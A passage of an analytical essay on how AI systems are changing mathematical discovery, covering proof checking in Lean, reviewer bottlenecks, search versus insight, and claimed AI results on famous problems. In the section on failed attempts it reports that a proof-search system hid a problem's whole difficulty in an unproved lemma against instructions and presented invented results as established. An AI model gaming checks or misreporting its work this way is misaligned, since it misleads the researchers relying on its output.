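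The last experiment matters most for new discoveries. Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to each invented fact and trained the models on the new version alone. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. A model that has learned of the 3SUM algorithm might likewise answer that the hypothesis is false and still approve a paper that assumes it. The training data would have to include explicit statements that the old claim is wrong, and reports of a discovery don't always include one for every claim it overturns.

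Recognising a fact is also much simpler than following a long argument. AI graders often accept flawed proofs, so a gap between finding and checking measured on facts doesn't carry over to research mathematics.

### Scarce expert readers

Kallel and El Louadi think better proof software can't remove the bottleneck of checking. They compare how many claims AI systems can produce each month with how many experts can judge. If generating one claim with a formal proof costs *g*, AI systems can produce budget / *g* claims a month. If an expert needs *a* hours to judge whether a claim's formal statement has the same meaning as the original question, and such experts can give *H* hours a month in total, they can judge *H* / *a* claims a month.

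The example at the start fits this model. OpenAI reported a cost of less than $2,000 per problem for its August release. At $2,000 each, a monthly budget of $200,000 pays for 100 claims. If a field's experts have 400 hours to spare and each judgement takes 40, they can judge 10 of those claims.

The argument has four steps:

1. AI drives g towards zero, and proof assistants check validity almost for free.
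2. The judgement about meaning, which used to come with reading the proof, becomes a separate task.
3. That task needs people who know both the field and the formal language. They are few, nobody pays them for it, and they would otherwise be proving theorems of their own, so a doesn't fall and H doesn't grow.
4. The share of certified claims that an expert has judged therefore keeps shrinking, and a certificate tells readers less and less about whether anyone has confirmed its meaning.

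The third step is the weakest. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that H is fixed only over a few years, since more mathematicians are learning formal languages. They also recommend that authors use Mathlib's definitions where they exist, so that readers have fewer new ones to check. That would lower a, so the effort a judgement takes depends partly on how people write the claim.

The supply of readers also depends on the claim. Dozens of people volunteered within a day to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI had a committee of five physicists for its Yang–Mills result. The shortage of readers is likely to be much worse for the hundreds of less famous results that OpenAI released in October. A fall in *a* would help most with these results.

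But the share of claims that experts judge will shrink unless a falls at least as fast as g. If g falls to a tenth and a to a third, the field produces 1,000 claims a month and experts judge 30. That is three times as many as before, but the share judged drops from 10% to 3%. So even if Kallel and El Louadi are wrong that a stays fixed, they could still be right that readers learn less about a claim's meaning from a certificate alone.

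### What AI formalization saves

AI systems can now do much of the translation of a paper into Lean. LeanMarathon, which Zhang and colleagues tested on two papers about Erdős problems, divides this work among four kinds of agent. The first drafts the formal statements and a proof plan. The second compares each main theorem with the version people supplied and reports any mismatch, but can't edit the file. Agents of the third kind prove one lemma each, and the fourth kind repairs the plan when a lemma turns out to be wrong.

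The three runs cost $257, $189 and $624 at the model's listed prices. That comes to about $153 per main theorem for the seven main theorems, or $4 per lemma or theorem proved. The longest run took about 41 hours of computing, even with agents working in parallel.

The agents also found mistakes in theorem statements. One theorem put an upper bound on an infinite sum. Lean assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge, so the formal theorem would have held even for a sum that grows without limit. The agents repaired it by requiring the sum to converge. A human reader could easily miss this mistake, because mathematicians normally take a bound on a sum to include the claim that the sum converges.

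People still supplied the target statements, and both papers rely on number theory that Mathlib covers well. All the agents used the same model, GPT-5.5, so the reviewer could share the drafter's misunderstandings.

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had to write its own formal statements for 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Lean accepted nearly all the statements, but only 57% to 62% of them had the intended meaning, depending on the underlying model. When the system was given a formal statement and only had to prove it, it succeeded on 83% of 248 theorems. An expert who relies on the system for statements can therefore expect about four in ten to have the wrong meaning, and Lean's check doesn't identify which ones.

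It can also finish other systems' work. Of 121 problems in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October collection, 22 lacked a complete Lean proof. Chen and colleagues completed three of these with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one needed about a hundred extra lemmas. The system sometimes chose a different construction from the original because it was easier to verify. For instance, if an argument needs a number C at least as large as two non-negative numbers A and B, a person might choose the larger one, while the system would choose A + B + 1 because it makes the later inequalities simpler for Lean.

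AI formalization has therefore reduced the work of checking proofs far more than the work of checking statements. This supports Kallel and El Louadi's second step. It also counts against their third, because an expert who receives a draft with its mismatches flagged has less to do than one who starts from nothing.

### When checking is part of the search

In some systems, generation and checking can't be timed separately. AlphaProof Nexus, from Google DeepMind, starts with a Lean file that states a theorem but doesn't prove it. A language model edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and the model uses them to decide on its next edit. The full version can also send a missing step to AlphaProof, an older system trained to prove theorems in Lean, which returns a proof, a disproof, or a message that it failed. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished attempts so that the system can build on the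 best ones.

Erdős problem 125 is an example of this process. It concerns two sets of whole numbers: those with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …) and those with only these digits in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large enough N. In one run, AlphaProof proved the easier steps of the system's plan but failed on the main one. The language model concluded that this step was too large and split it into smaller lemmas. AlphaProof then proved all of them, which completed a proof that no such fixed share exists.

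Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the full version on 353 Erdős problems that people had already written in Lean. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the failed searches. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $11,800 per solved problem.

A fast checker speeds up a search like this because the system uses it so often. Suppose a search needs 1,000 attempts and the model takes a minute to write each one. If each check takes a second, the search lasts 17 hours. If each check takes an hour, as a quick laboratory measurement might, the search lasts 42 days, and almost all of that time is spent checking. A slow check can even prevent a discovery. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a newer system,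 h1, failed on problem 125 because Lean ran out of time in every attempt.

Checking also speeds up generation before any search begins, because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a test. Wei thinks AI will be best at learning tasks that have a quick and reliable test.

But a checker can't replace good candidates. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the same loop with smaller language models, it solved none of the nine problems, and neither did AlphaProof on its own. A simple loop of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest. Finding a proof was the bottleneck on the 344 problems that the full system failed to solve, since checking a finished proof cost almost nothing.

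The failed attempts confirm this. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in other words, even when it was instructed not to. Other attempts relied on results that the system had invented but described as established. A person would have had to find these faults in an ordinary written proof, but here Lean did not accept the proofs.

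The filter saved experts a great deal of time. Mathematicians had to find and discard Aletheia's flawed proofs by hand, but with AlphaProof Nexus they only had to read the statements of theorems that Lean had already accepted. In the model's terms, formal checking raised the share of valid proofs among those reaching a person to practically 100%. But some of the human work had only moved to an earlier stage, because people had written the 353 formal statements.

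Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested their system on 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. This time, the language model Gemini wrote the formal statements. To catch bad translations, they required the system to prove that each formal definition gave the first few terms of its sequence before it attempted the question. The system proved 44 conjectures. *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that a person reviewed all 44 and found no mistranslation. However, Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the 44 as the proofs that a manual review found to be correctly formalized, so they may have removed some mistranslated ones before counting. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, so the result is better evidence of how cheaply AI can clear a backlog than of how it handles famous problems.

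People still had to judge whether the system had solved the intended problem, and in two cases they sent it back for another round. It first solved problem 125 for the wrong notion of density, because the informal question said only "density". People corrected the wording, and the system then solved the intended version. It also solved one of the mathematician Ben Green's problems for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that complex values were the real challenge. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that it worked.

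### Where the work has gone

There is now more mathematics to check. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted 47,127 papers listed under mathematics from January to August 2026 on the main server where researchers post their work before publication. That was 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025, and 11.9% more than the growth of other fields would have predicted. The share of authors with at least ten papers in those eight months rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. Nee and colleagues think AI is the likely cause, although their data show only that the jump happened in 2026. If referees could read no more papers than the year before, they would have got through only about three quarters of those they needed to read.

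In the experimental sciences, researchers describe a similar imbalance. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing.

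That is what the throughput model predicts when G rises faster than C. But the survey recorded impressions and had no comparison group of scientists without AI. A backlog can also grow because a scientist has more ideas worth testing, so a growing backlog isn't necessarily a loss. If testing is always the bottleneck, it is harder to explain why a quarter of the scientists saw their backlog shrink. AI may have helped them run or analyse tests faster, or discard weak ideas sooner.

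Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an example of better ideas reducing the need for tests. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and DeepMind's system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. With only five drugs tested, the difference could be due to chance. If two of the five worked and Co-Scientist had picked its three at random, it would still have picked both 30% of the time.

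Another case in the same article shows why testing remains necessary. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria acquire the means to spread between species. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first of five. The team could recognise it as correct only because they had unpublished evidence for it. Without that evidence, the system would have saved them years of looking for the idea, but they would still have needed time to test it. Google DeepMind points out that automated laboratories can help, although cells still take time to grow.

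In mathematics, some researchers now choose problems whose solutions they can check. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to attack open problems in the theory of Banach spaces, which have a notion of length and often infinitely many dimensions. They picked this field because they understood it well enough to verify the model's output. The model produced the main ideas and proofs for five new results, which fill about 100 pages. More of its claimed solutions survived their checks than they had expected, so here too the quality of generation made checking more productive. Readers have to rely on human checking because Acuaviva and Acuaviva did not formalize the proofs.

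A November 2026 paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song goes further in the same direction. It presents a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices, and runs in linear time, so the number of steps is at most a constant times the number of links. Whether such an algorithm exists had been an open question for decades.

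This problem also has a gap between how fast we can find an answer and how fast we can check one. A proposed tree is the cheapest exactly when every unused link costs at least as much as the most expensive link on the tree's path between the same two points. In 1992 Brandon Dixon, Monika Rauch and Robert Tarjan showed how to test this in linear time, but nobody knew how to find the cheapest tree that fast. Three years later David Karger, Philip Klein and Tarjan used a fast check to build a randomized method that finds it in linear time on average. The method finds the cheapest links in a random sample of the network, then uses the check to discard links too expensive to belong to the final tree.

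The new paper removes the need for random choices. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes its authors as saying that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three specialists describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. A few years earlier, they would have had to find the algorithm themselves. They don't say how long each stage took, so the paper can't show whether finding or checking was slower.

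## Whether discovery is limited by search or by insight

The specialists who published the new minimum spanning tree algorithm credit GPT-6.2 Astra with its main ideas, but we can't tell from that how the model reached them. It may have tried many known techniques until one worked, or found a better way to look at the problem. Psychologists call the first process search and the second insight, and have long disagreed about whether the two are really different.

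### Theories of search and insight

In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a problem as a space of states, with a starting state, a goal and a set of moves that lead from one state to another. Solving the problem means finding a series of moves that ends at the goal. Most spaces are far too large to explore in full, so people use heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising moves. One heuristic is to find the biggest difference between the present state and the goal, then look for a move that reduces it.

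In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a more general theory, that all real gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention", much as in biological evolution. A thinker produces varied candidates, tests them and keeps the ones that work. The variation is blind in that the thinker doesn't know beforehand which candidate will succeed, but it needn't be random. Experts guess better than beginners, but Campbell thought their shortcuts had come from earlier blind trials.

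The classic account of insight comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In a 1908 lecture he recalled working for weeks on a new class of functions and then leaving on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. In 1992 the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson explained such moments as changes in how a person represents a problem. He argued that people get stuck because their first picture of the problem leaves out the moves they need, and that they make progress again when they add information, regroup the parts of the problem or drop a restriction they had imposed without noticing.

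*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) illustrates the difference between search and insight with a well-known puzzle. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Someone who tries one arrangement after another learns almost nothing from each failure. Considering the colours of the squares shows that no arrangement can work. The two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but each domino covers one square of each colour.

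Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave people the mutilated checkerboard puzzle for *In Search of Insight* (1990). One student worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages with notes without solving it. People did better when the markings on the board drew attention to the pairing of the squares. Kaplan and Simon concluded that insight is also a search, but through possible representations of the problem instead of possible arrangements of the pieces. Poincaré had similarly thought that his unconscious mind combined ideas in great numbers and passed on only the combinations that appealed to his sense of beauty.

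### How much search an idea saves

If each try at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, a solver needs 1/p tries on average. With p = 2⁻²⁰, that is 1,048,576 tries. An idea that raises p to 2⁻¹⁰ cuts the average to 1,024 tries, a reduction by a factor of about a thousand.

By this measure, insight seems to be just efficient search. Suppose the solver also has to search for the idea, and one idea in 1,000 is good. Finding the idea takes about 1,000 tries and using it takes another 1,000, far fewer than the million needed without it. But this assumes that the solver recognises the good idea at once. If the solver can only test an idea by making 1,000 tries with it, testing 1,000 ideas takes a million tries and saves nothing. A new representation therefore helps only if the solver can tell that it is promising before it has produced a solution.

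Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, calls this ability a "nose" for progress. He suggested in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026) that language models make up for a weaker nose with wide knowledge and a huge number of attempts. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often told him that it had reduced the problem to a narrower one. These reductions sounded promising at first, but less so after five of them had led to no obvious progress.

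To compare insight with search speed, suppose each step of a proof offers 100 choices. A mathematician with good judgment tries three of them, while a machine tries ten but works a million times faster.

| Length of proof | Paths for the mathematician | Paths for the machine | Machine's paths divided by its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 59,049 | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 |
| 20 steps | 3.5 billion | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁴ |

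The machine finishes the short proof about six times as fast as the mathematician, who finishes the long one nearly 30,000 times as fast as the machine. If people keep an advantage anywhere, Gowers expects it to be on problems with deep, heavily branching search trees.

The measure assumes that p is above zero, but p is zero when the search is over arrangements of dominoes, because no single arrangement shows that all arrangements fail. A computer could check every arrangement on an ordinary chessboard, but the colour argument also covers boards of every other even size, which are too many to check one by one.

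A count of tries also measures only the search that an idea saves on one problem. Asvin G. gives the example of Leonhard Euler, who in the 18th century asked whether a walk through Königsberg could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Euler replaced the map with points and links and counted the links at each point. A walk must leave every place it enters, so only its first and last points can have an odd number of links. Königsberg had four such points, which rules out the walk. But the same approach also raised questions that nobody could have asked about bridges, such as how the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid are related. (Corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every solid without holes. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.) Asvin G. thinks this ability to open new questions determines how much mathematics a concept creates. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics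 in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding, which a count of tries doesn't measure at all.

### The claim that all discovery is search

Odrzywołek (2026), in *Diversity of EML-type operators*, writes that new knowledge always comes from "brute-force search in disguise". Andrzej Odrzywołek, a physicist in Kraków, had used such a search to discover an operation that can replace nearly every button on a scientific calculator:

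eml(x, y) = eˣ − ln y

For instance, eml(x, 1) = eˣ, because ln 1 is zero. Similarly, ln x = eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)). Only 80 formulas use the operation exactly three times with x and 1 as inputs, so a computer finds the one for ln x instantly.

Odrzywołek's argument starts with a schoolchild who solves an equation by trying one whole number after another. A teacher would tell the child to use a proper method, but somebody had to find that method first, and a computer can also search for methods by listing candidates and testing them. Explanations of why a method works usually come later. On this view, apparent insight is the reuse of something an earlier search found, as Campbell also thought.

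This shows that search could have found every method, but not that it did, or that it could have done so in the time available. Some 14 quadrillion formulas use Odrzywołek's operation 20 times. His own paper contains a formula that he considers far beyond the reach of direct enumeration. It recovers eˣ from the function F(x) = eˣ + ln x, and a person can derive it in three lines:

1. F(2x) − F(x) − ln 2 = e²ˣ − eˣ, because ln 2x = ln 2 + ln x.
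2. In the same way, F(3x) − F(x) − ln 3 = e³ˣ − eˣ.
3. Dividing the second result by the first gives eˣ + 1.

Anyone who knows how logarithms behave can skip nearly all the candidates an enumeration would have to test. Odrzywołek admits that he spent a decade rediscovering known results with brute-force searches, which he had begun by 2009. He believes brute force could have refuted the Jacobian conjecture years ago, but Tao thinks this is very unlikely.

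Defenders of the view that discovery is limited by search can reply that "search" includes search guided by knowledge and search for new representations. All discovery is probably search in that sense, but so broad a definition no longer explains why one solver needs a million tries and another needs a thousand.

### The claim that AI can only recombine

The opposite view is that some discoveries are beyond current AI systems no matter how long they search. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, makes the most careful case for it:

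1. Today's language models recombine pieces of reasoning that they have learned, and search for a combination that passes a test.
2. Such a search needs a fixed type of candidate, such as a set of points or a sequence of proof steps.
3. Some discoveries introduce a new type of object.
4. So these discoveries are out of reach for such models, and more computing power won't help.

The main example for the third premise is Évariste Galois's work on equations. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using radicals solves all equations of the fifth degree, although some of these equations can be solved that way. No list of examples could explain why some can and others can't. Galois linked each equation to a group of permutations of its solutions and showed that a property of the group determines whether the equation can be solved by radicals. The group was a new kind of object,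 and it became the basis of group theory.

Gangloff treats the first premise as a conjecture, which rests mainly on the observation that when AI systems chose what to look for, nearly all their famous results were examples or counterexamples. Others saw the same pattern that summer. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that AI had not yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem, though the article counts choosing a good direction as a form of creativity. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

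I doubt the second premise most, because Lean lets an author define new types of object.

A model that writes Lean files is therefore searching a space that contains the definition of a group, even if nobody has thought of groups before. The model might be extremely unlikely to write that definition and identify it as useful, but then the obstacle is the amount of searching required, whereas Gangloff claims that the discovery can't be reached at all. Gangloff could answer that nothing prompts the model to try this definition instead of millions of useless ones. That is a serious difficulty, but it is the one Gowers describes, and better judgement would remove it.

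It is also hard to say what counts as a new kind of object, since every new object is defined using older ones. Gangloff suggests that a new concept is usually short and leads to further results, while a counterexample is usually long and specific to its problem. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is specific but only 216 characters long, so length alone does not reliably distinguish the two.

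Recombination can also produce insight in Ohlsson's sense. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes an Erdős problem on which, according to Tao, everyone had started with much the same sequence of moves. ChatGPT used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply, and this gave specialists a new way to see the problem. Poincaré's insight as he stepped onto his bus also drew on existing mathematics, in his case non-Euclidean geometry.

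Gangloff usefully states what would refute this position. A system would have to propose a new category of object, and the consequences would later have to show that the category was valuable.

### The claim that good questions are the limit

A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought the hardest part of research is knowing which problems the available tools can solve and which approach to try. On this view, AI has made answers easy to get, and progress now depends on what people ask.

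OpenAI's October release is the best evidence that discovery is limited by search. According to thezvi, the company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single standard prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. But people had posed the problems. A system can learn to prove theorems because a checker rewards it for every correct proof, but no checker can determine whether a question is worth asking, and mathematicians may not know for decades.

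However, the same release shows that answers to good questions are still scarce. The model solved 372 problems, less than 10% of the list. AI systems also sometimes find something valuable that nobody asked for. For example, a model working on cryptography found the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis.

### The Navier–Stokes singularity

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI solved a version of the problem in which an outside force may push the fluid, provided the force is smooth.

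Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to build singularities. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, they combine infinitely many layers, each a smooth solution, into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had a singularity for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but its force was rough, just as adding infinitely many smooth waves can produce a jagged curve. They still needed a cascade whose total force was smooth.

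OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems after hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of them. Some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents found a singularity for the Euler equations without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged them to try different approaches and used its Codex software to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

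The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first ones started. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. They wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). Willison puts the public price of 300 billion such tokens at $15 million. At that rate, 130 billion would cost $6.5 million, which fits the estimate of several million dollars that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave Quanta.

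The smooth force was new, but the judges gave people most of the credit for the approach. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but that its Euler proof was totally different from theirs.

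In this case, people provided the representation, and a very large search completed it. Readers of Computational Complexity similarly argued that a known path reduces the search enormously, and that no such path exists for P versus NP. People also chose which problem the agents would work on. Gowers nevertheless became less confident that humans would still have a role. He told Mint, in *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, that a model capable of this could probably do many other things.

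### The Unique Games proof

A month later OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. A unique game is a network whose points each need a colour. Every link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. For example, with two colours, the rule might require the two ends to differ. If three points are linked in a triangle, you can satisfy this rule on at most two of the three links.

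If some colouring satisfies every link, it is easy to find. A program can choose a colour for one point, follow the links to colour the others, and start again with another colour if it meets a contradiction. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard when even a few links must fail. His conjecture says that, for any small fraction ε and enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell games in which some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the links from games in which no colouring satisfies more than ε. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a weaker version, in which the first kind of game has a colouring that satisfies about half of the links instead of nearly all.

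In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said the model's proof introduces a completely new construction. She knows the earlier attempts well, so she is a good judge of whether they already contained the idea.

This is strong evidence against the view that AI only applies known techniques to new problems. It is weaker evidence against Gangloff, who could classify the construction as a new example of a familiar type, since complexity theorists have long proved hardness by constructing a translation from one problem to another. If they later use the new construction on problems unrelated to unique games, it will begin to look like a new concept. The evidence is also compatible with the claim that all discovery is search, because Moshkovitz judged the finished proof, not the process that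 led to it.

### The route to the Riemann hypothesis

Tao said in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that mathematicians were fairly sure proving the Riemann hypothesis would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

AI systems had made two large advances before the final proof. In August a research version of Claude improved an old result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic says Claude did this unintentionally after being asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that the work extended earlier mathematicians' ideas. The software company MindStudio reports that Claude's agents tried roughly 650 failed approaches before finding the one that worked. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros from a strip of fixed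 width. Earlier results had excluded them only from a region that keeps getting thinner higher up the plane.

In a note quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), Alpöge says the full proof began with an attempt to combine "two quite different ideas" from a simplified setting, one of them already new and shocking. Alpöge then guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem, and Claude took it much further from there. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports that, by Alpöge's account, the argument contains "an astounding amount of mathematics".

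If Alpöge's account is right, the proof began with a person choosing a connection of the kind Tao expected. Alpöge doesn't say who found the shocking idea, or how much of Claude's later progress came from trying many routes. He is also an Anthropic employee describing his own work, though he gives Claude more credit than he gives himself.

Other experts have mainly judged how far the result goes beyond earlier ones. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said he had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann result in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, doubted that any human had been close to finding the proof but expected simpler proofs to exist, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece.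 Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026).

Alessandro Maria Masullo may have been closer than Conrey thought. He had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, they can compare the two arguments to see whether both depend on the same new idea.

### The invariant subspace problem

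On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles another famous problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which transform a space while preserving addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a subspace that the operator maps into itself. If you spin a globe, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis. On a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every linear operator has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the same is true of every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space. The question requires the subspace to be closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its convergent sequences, and the space to be separable, meaning that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point.

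Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators without invariant subspaces in the 1970s and 1980s, but on infinite-dimensional spaces that lack the geometry of a Hilbert space. The case of Hilbert spaces remained open, and in 2023 Enflo posted a claimed proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Claude's paper shows that some do not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

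All of these checks concern validity. The counterexample is new, because nobody had one for a Hilbert space, but specialists have had only days to compare its method with those of Enflo and Read. The paper's length doesn't show how hard the proof was to find. Five pages contain about 15,000 characters, and if each carries one bit of information, there are 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. A blind search through them would never finish, so the model must have had very good guidance. That guidance could have been a new idea or a thorough knowledge of the older constructions. A short proof makes it easier to find out which, because a specialist can read it in a day or two and look for any step that nobody had tried.

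### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

People posed all four of these problems, so the results don't test whether AI systems can choose good questions. Two studies of AI research come closer to testing this, and they seem to disagree.

Jaffe and Sherburn, in *TasteVal* (October 2026), gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in programming skill didn't affect the results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43% as much computing power for experiments to make the same progress. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

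*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 69%. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

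The tasks differ in what the model knows at the start and what it can learn along the way. In TasteVal the goal is fixed, and the result of each experiment helps the model choose the next one. Picking better experiments raises the model's chance of success per try, as in any efficient search. In TASTE the model has to decide which goal is more worth pursuing, and it gets no results to learn from. A model could therefore do well on TasteVal and poorly on TASTE.

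TasteVal measures progress on a task, while TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would turn out better. A low score on TASTE could therefore mean that a model has poor judgement or merely that its judgement differs from the experts'. Both studies concern AI research, so neither shows how well models would choose questions in mathematics.

### Experiments that could separate the positions

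The clearest test of the claim that search is enough would be to run the same model on the same problems many times. OpenAI's model solved about 9.3% of its 4,000 problems. If it had a 9.3% chance of solving each problem on every try, ten tries at each would solve about 62% of them. If its methods could reach only 9.3% of the problems, ten tries would solve hardly any more than one try did. The real result would probably lie in between. If the share solved kept rising with more tries, that would favour search. If it soon levelled off, that would suggest the model lacked something, but it would not prove that more search is useless, because a problem that ten tries fail to solve might be solved in a million.

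Researchers could then give the model a hint, such as one new definition, on a problem it has failed to solve in 10,000 tries. Without the hint, its chance of success per try is probably below 3 in 10,000. If it succeeds one time in ten with the hint, the definition has made the search more than 300 times as efficient. Researchers could next test whether the model can find such hints by itself.

These comparisons need controls. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI increased the number of agents, changed their prompts and switched to a more highly trained model, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raises a similar problem with the unit distance result. It reports that a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof, so the unreleased model may have succeeded through more search rather than greater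 ability. But someone who already knows that a conjecture is false can tell the model to look for a disproof, which makes the search much easier.

Testing whether a system has created a new concept is harder, because the idea may have been in its training data. Gowers suggests using weaker models that developers have trained without some of the mathematical literature. Odrzywołek's operation would suit such a test because it became public only in 2026, and he says that leading models trained before April of that year would have responded that it was impossible. Researchers could ask one of those models for a single operation that replaces the calculator's buttons, and record how many candidates it tries and whether it finds a general principle first.

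Gowers has also said that he would be convinced that models no longer lag behind people in this respect by a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points a set can contain, in a certain finite geometry, without three in a line. The 2016 method was unlike anything he had considered, it gave a far better bound than earlier work, and mathematicians soon found other uses for it. The Unique Games construction may also be unlike anything he had considered, and later papers will show whether it has other uses.

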